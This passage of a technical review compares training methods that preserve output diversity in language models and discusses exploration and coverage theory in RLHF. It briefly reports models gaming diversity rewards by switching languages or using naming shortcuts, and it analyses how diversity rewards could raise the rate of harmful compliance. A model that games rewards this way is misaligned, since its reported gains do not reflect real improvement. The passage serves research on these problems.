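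SPL offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than a higher temperature, but quality still eventually fell as diversity rose. One quality measure was the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical requests from outside the training data, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Another was a separate reward model, but Slocum and colleagues trained it on the same preference data as SPL. When the sample prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model's stories all called her Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 one story broke down into fragments of code. The SPL stories at α/β = 2 used different names, but one included an estranged brother who made little sense.

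SPL's effect on accuracy depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, settings slightly above α/β = 1 gave higher accuracy than DPO, and the models' probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. On easy and medium mathematics problems, plain DPO did best. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, SPL beat DPO by 10% and beat DPO with a raised temperature by 4%.

### Preference pairs in which rare answers win

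Developers can also keep the training objective and change the preference pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* introduces DivPO, which samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. A threshold separates a high-scoring group from a low-scoring one. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, answers scoring 7 or more form the high group and those scoring 3 or less form the low group. The rarest answer in the high group becomes the preferred answer in the training pair, and the most common answer in the low group becomes the rejected one. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these pairs. With a threshold of 0%, each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

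DivPO can measure how rare an answer is by the probability the model assigns to it, by the frequency of its words, or by asking another language model. In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before training, it produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows results from 10,000 outputs. Both DPO and DivPO used fresh samples throughout training, and DivPO measured rarity by word frequency.

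| Model | Different names, cities and jobs, as a share of valid outputs | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. The 45.6% improvement the paper reports is a difference in percentage points. Quality barely fell, and a format check leaves little room for bias in judging it. But the researchers trained and tested on the same single prompt, so the result doesn't show that DivPO keeps other kinds of output varied.

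The second task was to list five words that could be used in a story with a given title. With a 30% threshold, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, while its average quality score fell by 6.4%. The earlier example, in which DivPO used nearly twice as many words as DPO, comes from this task, so its sixteen "stories" were lists of five words. The researchers used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to pick the training pairs and score the results. They varied β for DPO and the temperature for the starting model, but did not compare DivPO with DPO at several temperatures.

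They then gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each.

| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 1% threshold | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 20% threshold | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

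At the 1% threshold, DivPO matches DPO in both score and variety. At 10% it has more variety and a lower score, but linear interpolation between DPO and the starting model gives about 734 words at that score, almost exactly DivPO's count. The large gain on five-word lists therefore nearly disappears in full stories, at least by these measures.

### Rewards for novelty and difference

In reinforcement learning, developers can add a reward for variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a technique from programs that learn to play games. A small extra network predicts the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token just chosen. The prediction error becomes a bonus, which is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the network learns to predict them. The model receives the bonus only when it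 chooses a token other than the most likely one, which happens about 20% of the time. PPO then trains the model on the usual reward and KL penalty plus a small multiple of the bonus.

The experiments covered four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained them to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled ten summaries per post at a temperature of 1. The results for Gemma-2B were:

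| Training | N-gram diversity | Embedding distance | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.52 |
| RLHF | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with curiosity | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

Much of the diversity gained with curiosity was in wording rather than meaning. Curiosity recovered 37% of the lost variety in wording but only 18% of the lost embedding distance. Across the four models, the ranges were 8% to 51% for wording and 6% to 18% for embedding distance. On general instructions, Gemma-2B with curiosity used more varied wording than the SFT model, but its answers were more alike in meaning.

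These tests used the same reward model as training. GPT-4 also judged quality on MT-Bench, a separate set of questions, where all four models scored slightly higher with curiosity than without. Quality therefore seems to have held up, and some of the variety lost under ordinary RLHF was avoidable. But Sun and colleagues did not check whether sampling the ordinary RLHF model at a higher temperature would do as well, since the two temperatures they compared were training settings. They acknowledge that the trade-off persists and that SFT models are generally more diverse. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity and lowered quality. This matches theory but differs from Kirk and colleagues' results with PPO.

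A reward for unusual tokens can encourage new wording without new ideas. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards differences in meaning instead. The method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier groups those that say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are original, each repeated joke scores 2/3 and each original one scores 1. DARLING multiplies the diversity score by the quality reward and trains with a version of GRPO. A repeated joke with a quality of 0.9 then earns 0.6, while an original joke with a quality of 0.7 earns 0.7.

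The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chats. GPT-4o judged the win rates in the table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing. Neither judge was used in training. The last column counts answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a set of requests with many good answers.

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers |
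|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

DARLING's result is the best counterexample among these methods to the claim that higher quality requires the usual loss of diversity. The result also held for a 70-billion-parameter model, which had a win rate of 80.4% and 4.26 distinct answers with DARLING, compared with 73.3% and 2.31 with GRPO. When Li and colleagues sampled the models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, DARLING had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than GRPO at both sizes.

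Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from dropping a normalization step in GRPO. GRPO normally divides the advantages for each prompt by the spread of its rewards, which magnifies tiny differences when the rewards are close together. Removing this step from GRPO without adding a diversity reward raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of DARLING's improvement. But it raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the gain in diversity does depend on rewarding it. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was lower than GRPO's (31.1% against 33.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

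The diversity count is less independent than the judgements of quality. The NoveltyBench researchers had trained their own classifier to recognise equivalent answers, and Li and colleagues trained DARLING's classifier on the same human labels. DARLING may therefore have learned to produce differences that this kind of classifier detects. For instance, a user asked for one suggestion of which shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model recommended Amazon four times. After training, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long justification despite the user's request.

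Competition mathematics is a stricter test because software marks the answers. For this test, Li and colleagues used a different classifier, trained on a language model's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. Qwen3-4B solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO.

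A version that rewarded unusual four-word sequences did much worse. On chat prompts it matched DARLING's quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics it solved fewer problems than GRPO on a single attempt, and it often earned the diversity reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

The table also includes a retest of DivPO on broader prompts than those in the original experiments. DivPO produced twice as many distinct answers as GRPO, but it was less diverse than the starting model and scored below GRPO in quality. The comparison can't isolate the effect of how DivPO chooses pairs, because DivPO uses DPO and the table has no ordinary DPO model. The retest also wasn't fully independent, since the two papers share several researchers at Meta.

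### One model with numbered modes

DARLING makes a model's default answers more varied, which is unhelpful for a question with one correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a method called MoDA that switches variety on through the prompt. During training, the system prompt ranges from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", with no description of the roles. The model writes one answer in each role, and each answer can receive a bonus for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. GRPO trains the single shared model on the results. Users can then run the model in several roles to get varied answers, or leave out the role number to get one answer.

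To discourage bad answers that are merely different, MoDA gives the bonus only to answers whose reward-model score reaches a threshold. It samples five answers from the starting model and sets the threshold at

$$\tau=s_{\min}+a\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ are their lowest, average and highest scores and $a$ is a constant. Further penalties apply to excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role. The threshold can be lenient. If the five answers score between 2 and 8 with an average of 5, and $a$ is 0.5, an answer needs only 3.5 to earn the bonus.

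The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, the starting model gave 18 different shades, and MoDA without reasoning gave 40. On open-ended chat prompts, MoDA raised the average embedding distance from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven general tests from 62.9% to 73.2%.

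That accuracy comes from the mode without a role number, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers. Most of the gain also came from two multiple-choice tests. On one, TruthfulQA, the starting model scored 22.2% without reasoning and 64.9% with it. With reasoning on, MoDA raised average accuracy by only 1 point, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

Three other tests scored the varied answers directly: NoveltyBench, HypoBench (a test of scientific hypotheses), and PreScience (in which the model proposes an idea for a future paper).

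| Test | Embedding distance, before and after | Quality score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench, no reasoning | 0.22, 0.47 | 4.58, 5.47 |
| HypoBench, no reasoning | 0.14, 0.55 | 4.03, 3.80 |
| PreScience, no reasoning | 0.16, 0.18 | 4.25, 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 0.26, 0.80 | 4.90, 3.39 |
| HypoBench, with reasoning | 0.16, 0.88 | 3.93, 3.71 |
| PreScience, with reasoning | 0.14, 0.19 | 3.79, 3.68 |

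Quality fell in five of the six cases, and quality and diversity both clearly improved only on NoveltyBench without reasoning. With reasoning on, MoDA's answers to the open-ended chat prompts had an average distance of 0.91, or a similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. Embedding models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but answers with so little in common may not all address the request.

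In the paper's samples, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times when asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best books. MoDA's six roles gave six different titles, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, seems a doubtful answer, and the repeated "night" suggests that the model used a shortcut to vary its titles.

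Training added diversity beyond what the prompts alone produced: MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than that of the untrained model with the same numbered roles. Training on quality alone made the roles' answers more alike, and training on diversity alone ruined accuracy whenever a role number was present. The main comparisons don't test each baseline at a range of temperatures, so they don't show how much diversity could have been gained by changing the temperature alone.

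The reported benefit has also changed. An earlier abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue*, presented at ICML 2026, gave improvements of 29.1% in embedding diversity and 22.4% in general capability. The later paper uses more capability tests and gives improvements of 265% in embedding diversity and 10.3 percentage points in general capability.

The MoDA experiments included a retest of DARLING on Qwen3-8B. With its original training prompts, DARLING raised embedding distance on the chat prompts from 0.132 to 0.185 and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.7%. With MoDA's training prompts, accuracy fell to 57.9%. These results did not fully support the claim that DARLING improves quality and diversity together, although the tests measured quality differently. Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, so an independent group would have to repeat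 both experiments to settle the question.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains a model on many tasks with a range of valid outputs, then tests whether the model can match the range that a new prompt calls for. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the tuned models predicted answers better than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and worse in 1. Their probabilities were better calibrated than those of both the base and the instruction-tuned versions in 9 of 15 cases.

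Fine-tuning can therefore preserve a base model's ability to fit many different distributions, which agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' results for surveys. But these comparisons measure steerability and calibration, not whether the model is as good an assistant as the instruction-tuned version, so they don't show that the same level of alignment is possible without losing diversity.

### Do the results extend to safety?

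Someone who believes the loss is necessary can object that these experiments test helpfulness and style. A lively story or a higher win rate is weak evidence that a model will refuse a dangerous request every time, which is where variety could do the most harm. The main tests of SPL, DivPO, curiosity-driven RLHF, DARLING and MoDA don't report refusal rates. SPL comes closest, because the human judgements in HH-RLHF concern harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but an average reward over both can stay high while a few answers are dangerous. TruthfulQA, which both SPL and MoDA used, tests common misconceptions, not refusals. Karouzos and colleagues measured both safety and diversity in their study of training data, but on separate tasks, and they weren't testing a method designed to keep variety.

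The way these methods work gives some reason for concern about safety. SPL flattens all preferences, including the preference for refusing. Suppose one answer in 10,000 complies with a dangerous request under DPO's target distribution. Setting α/β to 2 would raise this to about one in 100, if refusal and compliance are the only two outcomes.

DivPO rejects the most common low-scoring answer, so it will seldom use a rare harmful answer as the rejected example. In DARLING, suppose the model gives eight answers to a harmful request. Seven are equivalent refusals with a quality of 1, and the eighth complies and has a quality of 0.2. Each refusal differs from only one of the other seven answers, so it gets a reward of 1/7, or 0.14. The harmful answer differs from all of the others and gets 0.2, so training would favour it. MoDA's threshold would prevent this if the reward model scored the harmful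 answer low enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that varied answers could be misleading or unsafe, especially in medicine and law, and suggests adding verification or other safeguards.

None of this means that models must lose useful variety. Developers could switch off the diversity reward for dangerous requests, or give it only to answers that pass a separate safety check. A model could then write varied stories and still refuse dangerous requests consistently. However, training on one kind of prompt can change behaviour on others, so researchers would still have to measure refusals after diversity training, with enough samples per request to catch rare failures.

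## Why reinforcement learning needs varied outputs to explore

Narrow outputs also affect a model's further training. In RLHF the model learns from answers it writes itself, so if it never writes a good answer, it can learn about that answer only indirectly, from similar answers it does write. SFT doesn't have this limit, because people can supply examples the model would never have produced. Researchers call it "exploration" when a model tries outputs it doesn't yet favour to learn whether they are better.

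### Samples that teach nothing

Suppose developers collect comparisons during training by drawing two answers from the current model and asking a rater which is better. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, $r(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$, and that the rater prefers the first answer with probability $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison gives this much information about the weights θ:

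$$I=p(1-p)\,\big(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\big)\big(\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\big)^{\top}$$

If the two answers have the same features, the rater's choice provides no information. DPO has the same problem when the two answers are identical, because its loss is log 2 for every model and so its gradient is zero.

In the piano example, if a model recommends the piano 75% of the time, 37.5% of its answer pairs contain different instruments. For a model that recommends the piano 99% of the time, only about 2% do. To get 100 comparisons between the piano and the guitar, raters would have to judge about 270 pairs from the first model and 5,050 from the second. The other pairs can still show which wording people prefer, but not which instrument.

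The signal can also vanish when software checks the answers. GRPO draws a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If all the answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, so the rewards contribute no gradient. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A KL penalty can still move the model, but only back towards the reference model.

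Variety of wording or method doesn't help here unless it produces different rewards. A group of sixteen wrong solutions gives GRPO no learning signal, whether the solutions are different or identical. In the majority-voting example, the model that solves every problem half the time gets a useful signal from almost every group, while the model that always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest gets none.

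### How rare is too rare?

If a good answer has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. With sixteen samples, an answer with a probability of 0.01 appears about 15% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.0001 appears about 0.16% of the time. Across 1,000 such prompts, each sampled sixteen times, the good answer would appear for about 149 prompts in the first case and one or two in the second. A user who asks once would hardly notice the difference between 1% and 0.01%, but a 95% chance of finding the answer to a single prompt during training takes about 300 samples in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

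The first success matters most, because training can build on it. If one of sixteen answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. This update makes the successful answer more likely, so the next success should take fewer samples to find.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests how much a model's starting probability of producing the rewarded output matters. In one experiment, supervised training raised Qwen3-8B's chance of producing a chosen string to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning with a simple reward for that string then succeeded. The unmodified model and a model given contrasting supervised training both started at 0.00%, and both failed completely. In a reasoning task, a model first trained on the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact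 matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

These experiments vary the probability of the desired output, not the overall diversity of the model's outputs. The unmodified Qwen model presumably produced many different outputs, but the target string was not among them. Variety helps exploration only if it includes good outputs, and a fairly narrow model can explore well enough if the few kinds of output it produces are close to what the task rewards.

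### What coverage means

Theorists therefore measure coverage, which compares the sampling model with the distribution that training is trying to reach. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{G_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

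A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the target gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.0001, the coefficient is at least 5,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance. It can't exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, but for a range of 1 and β = 0.05 that limit is about 485 million.

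A single neglected answer can determine this maximum. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more detailed measure, the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=P_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the desired distribution π made up of answers that the model $\hat\pi$ produces at least $N$ times too rarely. Suppose a later task calls for the four good kinds of answer in equal proportions, and the starting model is the optimum from the earlier example. At β = 0.05, the model produces each of the rarer kinds about 10% of the time instead of 25%, so none is sixteen times too rare and $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is 0. At β = 0.01, three of the four kinds are about 5,500 times too rare, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is 75%.

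Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They add that researchers think GRPO also needs some form of coverage, but understand this requirement less well. In one experiment on graph reasoning, the model's divergence from the training data kept falling while its coverage sometimes got worse. A lower loss after SFT therefore doesn't guarantee a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

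Coverage matters for learning from preferences because a fixed dataset can't determine how to rate kinds of answers it leaves out. If every comparison is between two piano recommendations, a reward model can fit the data equally well whether it rates the guitar highly or poorly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by how much the features of answers vary under the sampling model compared with the target. Suppose the only feature is the instrument, and the target recommends the piano and the guitar equally often. The target's variance is then 1.3 times that of a sampler that recommends the piano 75% of the time, and 25 times that of one that recommends it 99% of the time.

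They prove a worst-case lower bound on the error of any method that learns from $n$ comparisons between answers drawn from the initial model. The error, measured by KL divergence from the target, is at least a constant times the coverage term divided by $n$, up to a ceiling. If coverage is 25 times worse, such a method may need 25 times as many comparisons. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) makes the same distinction between learning from fixed data, which requires a coverage assumption, and online training, which doesn't because the learner can actively explore.

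### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Online DPO draws new pairs of answers from the current model, collects preferences and updates the model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because nothing encourages the model to try unusual answers. They construct a case with only two possible answers, where the reference model very rarely gives the better one. If online DPO runs for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds in this case, there is a substantial chance that every model it produces falls short of the best objective value by at least 1/8.

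That limit is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, with one comparison per round, but only about 6 at β = 0.05. So the result is a serious warning for small β, but we can infer little from it about the value that Kirk and colleagues used in their main experiments.

Their alternative, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. With prompts left out, the next model minimises

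$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)-\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l)}\right)$$

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. Minimizing the first sum lowers the probability of answers that the reference model has already generated, which shifts probability towards other answers. The comparisons limit this shift, because if the model generates an unusual answer and raters reject it, the DPO term makes that answer less likely again.

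This is a form of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a standard principle in reinforcement learning. When the data leave several possibilities open, the learner acts as if the most favourable one is true, and either earns a high reward or gains useful information. The earlier formula for the reward, $R(y)=\beta\log\big(G_\beta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$, explains why a bonus on log-probabilities produces this optimism, since $\beta\log Z$ is the highest value the objective can reach. If the reward of an ordinary answer is known and the model gives that answer low probability, $\beta\log Z$ must be high, which is equivalent to assuming that better answers exist elsewhere.

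The guarantee replaces coverage by the reference model with a quantity called coverability:

$$C(\Pi)=\min_\mu\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Here Π is the set of models that training could produce, and μ is the best single sampler anyone could choose for covering all of them. With two possible answers, an even split makes this at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better answer. Xie and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, XPO's shortfall after $T$ rounds is with high probability at most proportional to

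$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\Pi)\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is the improvement over online DPO.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the set Π contains the optimum, and that no model in Π departs from the reference by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ in log-probability. Coverability must also be small, though for long texts it could in principle be as large as the number of possible answers. The algorithm has to find the exact minimum of its loss in every round, but the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop somewhere else.

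Drawing the second answer from the reference model also matters. Xie and colleagues note that if both answers come from the current model, exploration can fail even when the reference model has good coverage. One likely reason is that the two answers being compared are then nearly identical.

"Exploratory Preference Optimization" reports a small experiment comparing three rounds of its method, XPO, with three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO on Llama-3-8B. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO. But the paper also reports that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points on such tests, so the gains could be chance. The scores also don't show whether XPO found answers that DPO had missed.

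### Cheap feedback, expensive search

Exploration requires generating answers and getting feedback on them. XPO needs little feedback even if the reference model has poor coverage, so good coverage isn't necessary for learning from few comparisons. But Foster and colleagues prove that it is necessary for learning with little computation.

They analyse models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of $d$ features, much like training only the last layer of a language model. In the hardest case, one hidden answer earns a high reward. The algorithm can search through possible settings of the weights until one makes that answer likely, which takes exponentially many attempts as $d$ grows. Or it can draw answers from the reference model until the good one appears, which takes about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws. With enough features, any algorithm that asks for feedback on only a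 small share of all possible answers must draw a number of samples at least proportional to

$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

for rewards with a range of 1. At β = 0.05 the second quantity is about 22,000.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses more computation to reduce the amount of feedback it needs. In its first phase, the reference model generates many pairs of answers to each prompt. The algorithm gets feedback on a pair only if the difference between the two answers' features is unlike the differences it has already collected. In the piano example, it would discard thousands of piano-piano pairs and get feedback on the rare piano-guitar pair.

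In the second phase, the algorithm fits a reward function to the feedback and uses it to choose among further answers from the reference model. It ignores the fitted reward where the first phase collected too little evidence. The new answers then receive feedback, and the cycle repeats. The amount of feedback needed doesn't depend on coverage, but the number of answers the reference model must generate grows with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. A narrow reference model therefore requires more computation, but not necessarily more feedback from raters.

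Another theorem concerns algorithms that explore only by drawing answers directly from models in the trainable set, as XPO and online DPO do. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such algorithm can guarantee that it will both need little feedback and run in a reasonable time. Some problems also require selecting among samples after the model has written them, whatever bonus is added to the loss. These are worst-case results about simplified models, so they don't show that XPO is slow on ordinary tasks.

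Searching for an answer one part at a time can take much less computation. If the target makes each correct step of a 20-step solution twice as likely as the reference does, it makes the whole solution about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. For an algorithm that can restart from a partial solution, the gap is only a factor of 2 at each step. Foster and colleagues prove that such a method can work, provided the optimum has the same simple form at each step.

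*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to GRPO. It argues that methods that branch from many points spread their samples too thinly, sometimes with only two per branch, so it concentrates samples at selected points. If a correct continuation has a probability of 0.05, two samples have a 10% chance of including it, and sixteen have a 56% chance.

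### Can ordinary sampling repair its own coverage?

Kim and colleagues are more optimistic about passive exploration. In their analysis of online DPO, a large enough first batch of comparisons moves the model towards the target. The model then covers the target better, so its next batch is more informative. To reach an error of ε, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to coverage times ln(1/ε), while a method limited to the initial model's answers needs a number proportional to coverage times 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

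This doesn't contradict the warning from Xie and colleagues. Their example concerns the period before the good answer first appears, while the faster convergence begins only when each batch is large enough given the existing coverage. Kim and colleagues also assume that answers under the target still vary in every feature. A nearly collapsed target barely satisfies that assumption, so the result is least reassuring when β is low.

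*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also argues that training can do without optimism. It proves that, for fixed preference data, the amount needed grows only as 1/ε when the learner follows its current estimates. This rate is consistent with the exponential factor in Xie and colleagues' example, because that factor is constant when β is fixed, however large it is.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that existing optimistic algorithms tend to gather comparisons that don't resolve the most important uncertainties. In bad cases, their total loss can grow linearly with the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. Li and Yan instead direct comparisons to the reward differences that matter most for improving the model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human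 Feedback* (2026) identifies a more practical difficulty. Many bonuses depend on averages over the current model's outputs, which can't be estimated well from past comparisons with limited coverage. Its bonus depends instead on how uncertain the reward difference for each pair of outputs remains after the comparisons collected so far.

Both proposals reward informative differences rather than variety in general. A model could write the same piano recommendation in a hundred styles without showing how good a guitar recommendation would be.

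### Collapse and failed exploration are different problems

Even perfect exploration doesn't prevent collapse. In the grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the model trained with GRPO had found both destinations and still settled on one, so more exploration would not have helped.

Exploration can also fail without any collapse in diversity. Preference tuning had not narrowed the outputs of the unmodified Qwen3-8B model, but the model never produced the rewarded string. A broader target would not have helped, because training had no successful sample to start from.

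The two problems can also reinforce each other. If early training concentrates on the first acceptable answer the model finds, a better one may become too rare to sample. The model then stops short of the optimum of its objective, and its narrow outputs can be mistaken for the optimum. Researchers could test for this by inserting the better answer into the training samples. If the model learns to produce it, exploration was the obstacle. If the model still drops it after repeated exposure, the cause lies in the objective or the updates.

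### The sampler and the deployed model

The model that generates training samples doesn't have to be the one people use. Developers can sample from an earlier checkpoint, reuse stored answers from other models, or reward entropy during training and remove the reward near the end. Exploration therefore doesn't require deployed models to be diverse, though some people cite it as a reason to keep them that way.

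In the theory above, too, the impossibility result about exploration restricts only the models used for sampling, not the final one. Kim and colleagues propose a sampler, designed before training starts, that needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on the initial model's coverage. XPO's bonus encourages unusual answers, but its guarantee measures success by the ordinary RLHF objective. In the ten-kinds example at β = 0.01, a model that fully optimised that objective would still give one kind 99.99% of the time.

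*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compares deliberate exploration with random sampling from the base model. It argues that reinforcement learning needs deliberate exploration to reach its full potential, but does not settle which exploration techniques, if any, will scale to modern language models.

How much a separate sampler helps depends on whether the training method can make good use of answers that the model itself would rarely write. Suppose the sampler writes a good answer 1% of the time, while the model in training would do so only 0.01% of the time. An algorithm that maximises expected reward has to correct for the mismatch by weighting each such answer by 0.01. The average update is then as small as if the model had drawn its own samples, although it is less noisy. DPO doesn't shrink the update in this way. When training starts from the reference model,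 a pair pushes the scores of its two answers apart with a strength of β/2, however rare the preferred answer is.

The separation also weakens if a company trains its next model on conversations with the current one. The deployed model is then the sampler, and the range of answers it gives limits what the company can learn about users' preferences, unless the company sometimes shows users answers from another source.

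### Why the order of training matters

When RLVR follows preference tuning, a loss of diversity that doesn't harm users can still limit what RLVR discovers. Suppose preference tuning reduces the probability of an unusual but correct method from 0.01 to 0.0001. The chance that the method appears at least once in a group of sixteen samples then falls from 15% to 0.16%.

A KL penalty may add to the problem, because the tuned model usually becomes the reference. For example, the unusual method might be the only one that works on a new task, so that training would have to raise its probability to one half. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be about 0.08 units of reward if the reference probability is 0.01, and about 0.20 if it is 0.0001. If success earns a reward of 1, expected reward rises by about 0.5, which exceeds the penalty in both cases. The penalty is therefore a smaller obstacle here than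 finding the method.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the penalty can hinder learning in robot control. Reference policies were trained to imitate experts. In situations unlike the demonstrations, their action distributions became very narrow, although no evidence justified this. The penalty then kept the robot close to poor actions. Part of the gradient grows with the inverse square of the reference policy's spread, so a reference ten times narrower makes that part a hundred times larger, and learning became slow and unstable. Using a reference policy whose spread stayed wide in unfamiliar situations solved the problem. The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they choose tokens while these robots choose from a continuous range of movements, but the case shows how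 an overconfident starting model can obstruct later learning.

Starting reinforcement learning from the base model isn't always better. Earlier training can reduce coverage by making good alternatives rarer, but it can also improve coverage by fixing problems such as unreliable formatting. Suppose a base model answers in the required format 5% of the time and uses an unusual method in 10% of those answers. Then 0.5% of its answers both use the method and have the right format, and 7.7% of groups of sixteen answers contain at least one of them. If tuning makes the format reliable but reduces the method to 2% of answers, the share of groups rises to 28%. If tuning reduces the method to 0.1% of answers, the share falls to 1.6%.

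## Experiments on exploration after diversity has fallen

The calculations so far show how lost diversity could slow later training, but not how often it does. Three claims need separate evidence: that low entropy accompanies stalled learning, that it causes the stall, and that restoring entropy ends it. Experiments with preference-based training are the most relevant, but much of the work on entropy uses RLVR.

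### Entropy during RLHF

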